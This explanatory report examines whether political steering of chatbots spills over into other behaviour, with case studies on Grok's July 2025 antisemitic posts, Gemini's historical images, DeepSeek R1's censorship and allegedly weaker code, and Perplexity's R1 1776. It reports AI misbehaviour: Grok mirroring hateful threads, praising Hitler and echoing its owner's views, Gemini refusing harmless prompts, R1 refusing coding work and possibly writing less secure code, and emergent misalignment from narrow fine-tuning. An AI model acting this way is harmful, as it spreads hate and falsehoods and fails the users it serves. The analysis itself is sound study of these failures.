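# Can a chatbot's politics be adjusted without causing wider misbehavior?

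## What is ideological steering, and what would count as spillover?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answer questions about taxes, immigration and abortion as well as recipes and homework. Each runs on a language model, a program that composes text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots handle political questions in recognizable ways. A chatbot may volunteer an opinion or withhold one, and it may help one side with an essay but refuse to help the other. Developers, owners and governments have all tried to change this behavior. Ideological steering is any deliberate change to a model's instructions or training meant to alter how it handles political matters. It includes de-biasing, which aims to remove a political lean, and re-biasing, which aims to install a chosen one.

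Changing how a model talks about taxes may also change how it talks about other things. Spillover is a change in behavior outside the topics the steering was meant to affect. This concern became widely known in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X.

### How a chatbot gets its political manner

The process starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages and other documents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the collections used to train three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning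 ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The researchers then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with those in the models' answers. The two correlated strongly, at 0.88 on average, and in most cases the match was already present after pretraining alone. However, eight issues make a small sample, and the correlation was not statistically significant for one of the three models. Ceron and colleagues also note that a correlation does not prove that different documents would have produced different politics.

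A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on example answers. OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes these examples as ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Customers can repeat this step on a finished model with a small set of their own examples, and most experiments on ideological steering use this method. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes.

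The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. At OpenAI, the ratings reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers can also deliberately shape a model's politics at this stage. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in its chatbot, Claude, since early 2024. One of them is to answer so that nobody could identify the chatbot as conservative or liberal.

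The last layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before every conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic describes training the model to be politically neutral, then repeating this as explicit instructions in every conversation. The company says the system prompt is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference. Few-shot prompting is a similar method that puts a few example answers in the prompt, also without changing the weights.

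An owner can change some of these layers much faster than others. A system prompt is text that an owner can rewrite within an hour. In April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours and was possible only because that model already existed. Putting new behavior into the weights takes a training run. OpenAI's five major updates to ChatGPT's model over the preceding year each involved new post-training, which means everything that follows pretraining. A customer's fine-tuning run can be far smaller. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, moved the politics of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with only 50 to 200 example answers. Pretraining is the slowest to change,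 because redoing it means building a new model.

### Three kinds of spillover

Suppose a chatbot's owner wants only to make it less hostile to tax cuts. The change works, and the chatbot now discusses them fairly. The following invented examples show what else might have changed.

The chatbot's opinions may shift on other political topics. For example, it might once have laid out both sides when a user asked about prison sentences, but now argues for longer ones. The answer need not be false or shocking, and many voters would agree with it, but the owner didn't ask for this change.

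Answers may also become extremist or harmful. For example, a user might ask what should happen to people on welfare, and the chatbot might reply that they should lose the vote and go to labor camps. No mainstream party holds that position, so the answer is more than a shift in ordinary partisan opinion.

The model may also become less truthful. When asked what is warming the planet, it might say that scientists are evenly split over whether humans have much to do with it. This is a counter-consensus claim, a factual claim that most experts in the relevant field reject. A steered chatbot that says every tax cut pays for itself is a borderline case. The falsehood is within the target topic, so it is not spillover in the strict sense, but it is still an error, and the owner asked only for less hostility.

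These kinds of spillover do not always occur together, so a test for one reveals little about the others. Graham and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers would engage with race science when a question framed it in academic terms, but resisted conspiracy theories.

Extremist answers resemble a well-studied problem outside politics called emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

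### What "contained" would mean in practice

A political adjustment is contained if it changes the target behavior but leaves a broad set of other behaviors unchanged. Both conditions are judged against the starting model, meaning the model before steering.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, turned this into simple arithmetic. They put a few thousand questions on six topics to a model and had each answer labeled left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). The model's score on a topic is the average of the labels, or equivalently

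score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers,

and the shift is the score after the steering minus the score before it. Take a model whose answers on gun control are 60 percent left, 30 percent neutral and 10 percent right. Its score is −0.5. Someone now fine-tunes it on answers about immigration, and its answers on guns become 40 percent left, 30 percent neutral and 30 percent right. The score is −0.1 and the shift +0.4, on a topic that the training never touched. (The figures are made up.) The model still leans slightly left on guns, and spillover has occurred all the same.

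Graham and colleagues refined the procedure. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they averaged repeated answers and counted a subject as shifted only if the change was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also included questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Answers to these hardly changed after training on partisan economics. If they had changed as much as the political answers, the more likely explanation would have been that fine-tuning had disturbed the model in general.

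This report compares the steered model with the starting model rather than with a neutral ideal, partly because nobody agrees on where neutral is. The choice of baseline also affects what counts as spillover. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to be balanced, the resulting model was to the right of the starting model on other subjects. That is a change on subjects the training data did not cover, though someone who thinks the starting model is too far left could call it a correction. An owner who had ordered balanced economics would want to know about it in either case.

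However, a test can miss shifts on subjects that nobody thought to include. The flattery episode at OpenAI illustrates this problem, although it didn't involve politics. Before launch, the company's automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. The strength of a claim that a political adjustment is contained likewise depends on which subjects were tested. It also depends on how many answers were sampled, since a small test can miss a modest shift.

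### Who does the scoring

Experiments like these produce more answers than people can practically read, often thousands, so most use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge follows written instructions and returns a label or a number. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, a version of GPT-5 rated answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions presented as the chatbot's own. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

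The obvious weakness is that the judge may have its own political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) checked for this by having three judges from different companies score three control answers, one plainly left-leaning, one plainly right-leaning and one balanced, on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The balanced answer should have scored near zero, but it averaged 15.5, somewhat to the left, and the judges' scores for it hardly differed.

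Comparing scores with the starting model's solves part of this problem. If a judge places every answer 15 points too far left, the error is in both the before and after scores, and subtraction removes it. Subtraction doesn't correct an uneven scale, though. In the same check, the left-leaning answer scored 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, about 35 and 78 points from the balanced answer. The check used only one answer of each kind, so the right-leaning one may simply have been more extreme. But if judges do stretch the right half of the scale, a push to the right will look larger than an equal push to the left.

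High agreement among model judges shows that they are consistent, but judges that learned from similarly slanted text could be consistently wrong. Anthropic found that its own model and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the same verdict on even-handedness (whether opposing political requests get help of equal depth and quality) 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. Where the two models disagreed, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that they weighted the instructions differently. Comparing judges with people is the better check, and the results vary. Chen and colleagues report high agreement between their judge, GPT-4, and three human annotators. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the averaged scores of three model judges correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.63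 over 100 answers, but the researchers deliberately chose those answers from the condition where the judges agreed least.

Some tests don't use a judge. Graham and colleagues repeated their measurement with forced choices between answers A and B, which a simple script can count, and found the same pattern of shifts. Forced choices are a cruder measure than open answers, but a result that holds under both deserves more confidence than one that relies on a judge alone.

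### Where unsteered models start

Studies have usually found that unsteered models lean left. Chen and colleagues found a left lean in all four models they examined. It was strongest on gender, race and the economy, and some models were close to neutral on science. In Khetan and Khetan's role-play scenarios, seven of eight models leaned left, with averages between about 25 and 39. A balanced answer scored 15.5 with the same judges, so the judges probably account for some of that distance, but not all of it, because human readers also report a lean. The political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer and their colleague Hall showed answers from 24 models to more than 10,000 Americans. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of 30 political questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

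Evaluations differ on Grok's political leaning. It was the only model on the right in Khetan and Khetan's test, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that its average could not be distinguished from zero. Other evaluations found that it leans left, like most models, according to the survey of earlier work in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's online encyclopedia.

A more basic objection to the usual finding that models lean left comes from a Swiss study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which gave 66 models an abstract political questionnaire and nine leading models 48 actual referendum questions. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but were centrist on the referendums, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. Two models voted no on more than four-fifths of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike,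 which looks more like an aversion to change than an ideology. The usual finding therefore depends partly on the tests used. This matters less for measuring spillover, provided that researchers use the same test before and after steering, since comparing scores from two different tests would be worthless.

The starting lean matters when comparing pushes in opposite directions. On the scale from −1 to +1, a model that begins at −0.6 can move 1.6 points to the right but only 0.4 to the left. A larger rightward shift may mean that right-leaning training is more effective, or merely that the model had more room to move right. The starting lean also makes de-biasing hard to distinguish from re-biasing. A model that moves from −0.6 to −0.1 has moved both to the right and toward the middle, and readers can't tell from the score alone which its owner intended.

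## What does the Grok episode of July 2025 show?

Elon Musk's intentions for Grok are unusually well documented because he posted about them on X. In June 2025 he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Musk also asked users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. xAI discloses little about Grok's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok was trained on any of these replies. Changes to Grok's system prompt are better documented, and most of the evidence about July 2025 concerns them.

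### From the July 4 update to the shutdown

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly." Over the holiday weekend, according to Czopek, the company changed Grok's published system prompt. It added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," as long as they were well substantiated. The exact date is uncertain, as *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites an outside programmer who placed the change on Monday, July 7.

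Users soon noticed more partisan answers. When one asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok replied that it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By Sunday, July 6, Grok had also given an antisemitic answer. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that when a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes into films, Grok said yes and named Jewish executives.

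At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code behind the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. According to *MechaHitler*, 80,000 Hours' video reconstruction of the following day, the first strange replies were in Polish, and in them Grok joined in obscene abuse of the politician Roman Giertych. Around 8 a.m. Pacific time on July 8, a fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg, created to provoke outrage, celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. When users brought Grok in, it called Steinberg a radical leftist and added, "that surname? Every damn time," a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names.

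Later that day a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem," and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, it wrote approvingly of rounding people up and stripping them of their rights. It also called itself MechaHitler, a video game reference that a user had supplied, and wrote sexually violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator on X. xAI switched off Grok's text replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as planned.

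### The explanation xAI gave on July 12

xAI published an apology and a technical account on July 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its main passages, and an unofficial copy, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the rest. The company wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model." The July 7 update had reactivated deprecated code, meaning old code no longer intended for use, and for 16 hours this code added an outdated set of instructions to what Grok read.

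To find out which instructions mattered, xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments." In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and checks whether the fault disappears. The company blamed three lines:

- One had Grok speak bluntly, without worrying about offending "people who are politically correct."
- Another had it pick up a post's tone, language and context and mirror them in its reply.
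- The last called for engaging replies, written "just like a human," that did not restate what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone and context, which it said had led Grok to follow earlier posts in the thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI deleted the added instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong.

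The added set contained eleven instructions, and some that xAI did not blame also had a political tone. One described Grok as "maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically blunt). Another described it as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

The failure appears to have been confined to Grok's public account, which supports xAI's explanation. The company said that no other service using its models was affected. Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from the day after, that by all reports the private Grok chat had stayed normal while the public account misbehaved. If training had damaged the model, the private chat should have shown some of the same behavior, assuming that both ran on the same model. A fault in the instructions given only to the public account fits these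 reports better.

It is harder to confirm what those instructions were. xAI did not blame the published line about politically incorrect claims, though many accounts treat it as the cause. That line required evidence for such claims, whereas one of the lines xAI did blame concerned attitude and had no such condition. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this second line was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. Its absence is compatible with xAI's account that old code inserted the line by accident. But it also means that outsiders have only xAI's word for the line, and that the published prompt was not a complete record of the instructions Grok received.

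The deprecated code can't explain the Hollywood answer, which came at least a day before that code went live. The weekend's prompt change may have caused the answer, but so may the user's question, which already assumed that some group was injecting subversive themes. Asking Grok the same question several times under its June prompt would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

Mirroring is a serious alternative to ideology as an explanation for the July 8 posts. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the Hitler answer appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab, and neo-Nazi accounts elsewhere goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. A chatbot instructed to match the tone of such threads could produce Nazi rhetoric without any general shift in its politics. Grok also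 praised Hitler when users baited it that day, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up, and this inconsistency suggests mirroring too. The sexual material about Stancil also has more to do with compliance than with conservative opinion.

However, mirroring doesn't explain everything. The historian Angus Johnston objected that at least one antisemitic post was not prompted by a bigoted thread. The Steinberg exchange partly supports his objection. The fake account's post was hateful, but toward white children, and in the published accounts Grok introduced the remark about a Jewish surname. CBS News reports that when users asked what the remark meant, Grok called it a "cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme." The thread could have supplied the hostility but not the antisemitism, which perhaps came from pretraining or from other posts on X that Grok had retrieved. The blamed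 line about offending people may then have made Grok more willing to repeat it.

Retrieval may also have made Grok's answers worse as the day went on. Grok can search X while composing a reply, and by midday X was full of screenshots of its most extreme answers. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok found these and continued in the same character. This is speculation about July 8, but a similar loop did occur a few days later in Grok 4. According to xAI, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler."

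xAI's ablations could settle much of this, but the company published only their conclusion. It gave no count of how often Grok produced extremist replies with the full set of instructions, or with each line removed. So it is unclear whether the line about political correctness was necessary, or whether the two lines about tone and engagement would have been enough. A convincing test would also include hostile left-wing threads. If Grok had echoed calls for violence against the rich as readily as calls for violence against Jews, mirroring would be the better explanation.

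Mowshowitz, writing before xAI's statement, doubted that a prompt was enough to cause Grok's behavior. He was confident that the published line would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. xAI later disclosed a different, longer set of instructions, which weakens his argument. It is still reasonable to have doubts about Grok in particular, because a model with weaker safety training might need less prompting to misbehave.

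He also cautioned against treating the screenshots as a sample. Users were trying to get outrageous replies and shared the worst ones, and messages to Grok can contain instructions that are invisible in a screenshot. The posts show that Grok could give such answers in public, but not how often it did. It is also unclear what xAI's own testing had found. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office posted, members of Congress asked whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism.

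### What the prompt changes did to ordinary answers

The effect on Grok's everyday politics is better measured. *New York Times* reporters ran Grok with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, with each prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes the results. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

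By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk wanted to change Grok's politics generally, including on social issues, so these leftward shifts are better described as a failure to produce the intended change than as spillover in the strict sense. The counts give only the direction of each shift, so a slight change in wording may count the same as a reversal.

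The comparison is still valuable because the reporters varied the prompt and could attribute the differences to it. They also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. Much of the public chatbot's slant therefore came from text that xAI could rewrite overnight. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts one case in which Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization and Musk promised to "fix that by morning." The new answer was "low fertility rates," a favorite concern of his. The *Times* did not test for extremist replies, so its results can't show whether the same prompts made the outburst of July 8 more likely.

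### The permission returns in Grok 4

After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use on X. But two days after Grok 4's launch, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) noted that the new model's prompt contained a similar permission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces the revised wording, which allowed politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims." On July 15, according to the *Times* analysis, xAI also returned the public Grok on X to an earlier prompt that contained the permission.

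If the permission alone had been enough to produce the July 8 posts, restoring it should have produced more. The Decoder's summary of the *Times* chronology mentions no second round of such posts after July 15. This is only weak evidence, because a short news item is not a systematic search and xAI had changed other instructions in the meantime. Still, it suggests that the permission produced the posts only in combination with something else, such as the mirroring instruction.

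Users noticed a different political problem in Grok 4, which sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for what Musk had written about the conflict. The system prompt contained an instruction to find sources representing all parties, but none to consult Musk's views. Rephrasing the question as "Who should one support" produced a longer answer with a range of sources, and a question about the best type of mango prompted no search for Musk's views. The news agency AFP, whose tests Space Daily carried, also found that Grok consulted his views on certain questions but not on most.

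xAI confirmed the behavior on July 15. In the explanation that Willison quotes, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that since xAI had built it, it should look up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line requiring "independent analysis" and said that it was working on a fix to the model itself. The case is awkward for anyone who hopes to judge a chatbot's politics by reading its prompt. Grok's answers could follow its owner's views without any instruction to do so, merely because the model had information about who owned it.

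In the July 2025 prompts, xAI also instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media and X users as biased. It allowed Grok to ignore users' demands for a partisan reply or a fixed format on subjective political questions and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. xAI, now operating as SpaceXAI, still keeps a public repository of Grok's prompts. But the company can revise them at any time, so the July 2025 wording doesn't show what prompts Grok uses today. The published files may also lag behind the deployed version. In 2025 xAI updated them by hand, which Willison criticized as inadequate.

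### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

An earlier incident shows spillover more clearly than the July posts do. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk had been promoting the claim, which experts and a South African court reject. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company did not disclose who was responsible, but it began publishing Grok's prompts in response to the incident.

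The behavior probably spread because the system prompt applies to every conversation, so an instruction without a clear limit can affect any answer. But the change affected Grok's topics more than its conclusions. When asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok ignored baseball, called the genocide claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had described it as imagined.

In the same week, Grok also said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the unauthorized modification too, though its statement is the only evidence for the connection. If xAI is right, an instruction about South Africa led Grok to question the established Holocaust death toll, which would be a striking case of spillover into factual answers.

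### Does Grok show that political re-biasing backfires?

Many commentators drew a general lesson from these events. The American Prospect (2025), for example, argued that attempts to make Grok more right-wing ran into associations between concepts inside the model. Generalizing from Grok depends on five premises, some of which have better evidence than others.

1. *xAI deliberately steered Grok to the right.* The record supports this well. Musk complained publicly about left-leaning answers, xAI changed the prompts, and the *Times* test found that most answers moved right. Musk would describe the aim as neutrality or truth, and so as de-biasing, but that does not alter the direction of the push.

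2. *Grok then produced extremist answers.* This is beyond dispute, since xAI apologized for them. Their frequency is unknown.

3. *The steering caused those answers.* The evidence is mixed. The Hollywood answer followed the July 4 update and preceded the deprecated code, which suggests that the weekend's changes may have contributed. The flood of extremist posts, however, began only after the code change late on July 7. xAI presents that change as an accident, although someone at the company had written the old instructions on purpose at some earlier time.

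4. *The political content of the instructions was responsible.* The public evidence can't establish this. One of the three blamed lines was political and the other two were about style. A company that wanted a livelier chatbot and had no interest in politics might have written the latter two, and might have had trouble on a platform where neo-Nazis were testing the result. xAI's unpublished ablations are the obvious place to look for an answer.

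5. *The same thing would happen with other models, methods and political directions.* Grok offers almost no support for this. It is one company's product on one social network, and nobody ran the comparison with a leftward push of equal strength. By xAI's account the failure also lay in the instructions and not in the weights, so the episode says little about what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on political answers.

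The record does show that small changes to a public chatbot's prompt can shift its political answers within days, and that xAI twice failed to notice a harmful change before its users did. A company could make the same mistake while trying to move a chatbot to the left or toward the center.

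## Have other politically steered models misbehaved in unexpected ways?

Companies other than xAI have also steered their models, for different reasons. Google tuned an image generator to show a wider range of people. DeepSeek trained its models under Chinese content rules, and Perplexity later retrained one of them to remove the censorship. In each case, the steering may have caused changes the developer didn't intend, but the evidence for this is much stronger in some cases than in others.

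### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, a feature that generated pictures of people. Users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that Gemini would not depict white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused images of people on a Thursday, about three weeks after launch, and explained itself the next day. The 2025 US executive order on federal AI later cited such images as an example of what it opposed.

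Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as producing violent or sexually explicit pictures or depicting real people. The tuning was also meant to ensure that users who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, would see people of more than one ethnicity. Raghavan presented this as a way to serve users around the world and did not call it political. But how a company should represent race is a contested political question, so the tuning fits a broad reading of ideological steering.

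According to Raghavan, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Gemini showed a range of people when asked for dog walkers, as Google wanted, but also when asked for German soldiers of the 1940s. Grok's remarks about South Africa probably spread to answers about baseball in a similar way. Gemini's images were false and could have misled users who knew little history, but they did not endorse Nazism, so they were not extremist in the way that Grok's posts were.

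Raghavan also wrote that the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless prompts. He did not say the diversity tuning caused this, and the tuning against violent and explicit pictures could equally have done so. The refusals are therefore weaker evidence of political spillover than the historical images are.

The cause of the errors in the historical images is reasonably well established, because Google could inspect the system, its explanation was embarrassing to the company, and the errors closely resemble the behavior that the tuning was meant to produce. However, Raghavan did not say how often historical prompts went wrong, how the feature had behaved before the tuning, or whether "tuning" meant changing the weights or adding instructions to users' requests. The feature ran on a separate image model called Imagen 2, so the episode provides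 little evidence about whether Gemini's written answers changed.

### DeepSeek and the security of its code

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek has not disclosed R1's training data, so outsiders must infer the political steering from the model's behavior.

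In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 rarely refused outright. In 97 percent of cases it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to the Chinese government. The censorship was present even though the researchers ran R1 themselves, without DeepSeek's app or website. US government testers also ran DeepSeek's models locally and concluded that the censorship was in the weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

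CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether political sensitivities also affect the code R1 writes. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code can be dangerous. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They added phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan," to a system prompt that described the model as an assistant that generates code. They tested each task in 121 configurations and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

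A model judge rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale, and compared with those ratings, the judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt had no added phrases, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50 percent. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then declined to provide it.

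CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it gives a rate only for the Tibetan control system. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most striking results. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable ones. The most striking result from so many configurations is likely to overstate the typical effect.

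The Tibet prompt also added both a place and an industrial control system. Figures that CrowdStrike had given the *Washington Post* two months earlier help separate their effects. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports from the *Post* article that 22.8 percent of R1's code for industrial control systems was flawed even when the request named no sensitive group or place. If the two sets of figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only about four percentage points.

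The largest published effect was for the Islamic State. Flaws rose to 42.1 percent when the control system was for that group, and DeepSeek refused 61 percent of the group's requests. China bans the Islamic State, but developers elsewhere also train models not to help terrorists. R1 may therefore write worse code for any group it associates with harm, and Chinese political training could have added Falun Gong to that category. Results from Western models would help test this. CrowdStrike gave several of them the same prompts but reported only their baseline rates.

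### Why might political words change the code?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. The company suggests that training in favor of the Chinese government taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that these associations lowered the quality of unrelated work. It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

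The *Washington Post* raised other possibilities, including sabotage and a shortage of good training material from some regions. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that the code was also weaker for projects linked to Taiwan. Taiwan has a large technology industry, so a shortage of material is a less convincing explanation there than for Tibet. The only published evidence for sabotage is the pattern itself, which the other explanations would also produce.

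One of Naseh and colleagues' findings makes CrowdStrike's explanation somewhat less likely. They had R1 summarize and translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, as well as Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship in either task. R1's political training seems to affect its answers to direct questions most. It would be a little surprising if the training didn't affect summaries of these articles but made code for a Tibetan bank worse. However, R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong show that the training can have some effect on programming.

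An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four tests by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz and a colleague. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its trigger phrases and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. Next, they had the model judge answer simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also gave R1 general programming problems. Finally, they ran 282 samples from an existing security test that checks code with a conventional program instead of a model judge. They found no noticeable difference between the trigger phrases and the control in any of these tests. On one set of programming problems, R1 began refusing only after the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group."

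This is useful evidence, but it doesn't refute CrowdStrike. The first test had only 100 answers per condition, too few to detect an eight-point difference reliably. Even without a trigger, its judge rated about 85 percent of the code as vulnerable, compared with 19 percent in CrowdStrike's test, so there was little room for an increase. The researchers say that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out details that may matter. The test of 282 samples avoids some of these problems, and its result is stronger evidence against CrowdStrike's finding.

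The steering of R1's political answers is well documented, but the effect on its code is uncertain. Even if the effect is real, nobody outside DeepSeek can compare R1 with a version without the political training to see whether that training caused it.

### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025, a version of R1 it had fine-tuned to answer the questions R1 censored. Human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and the company built a classifier to recognize text about them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that this produced 40,000 prompts in several languages. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company paired the prompts with factual answers that included written reasoning. This is far more data than Graham and colleagues needed to move GPT-4.1's politics.

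Perplexity's documentation for *R1 1776* describes two kinds of test. The company asked the model more than 1,000 sensitive questions and had human annotators and model judges check for evasive or sanitized answers. It also ran math and reasoning benchmarks, on which the model performed about as well as R1. The documentation lists no tests of harmful requests, general factual accuracy or political topics unrelated to China. An unintended shift in the model's views on American taxes, for example, would have gone unnoticed.

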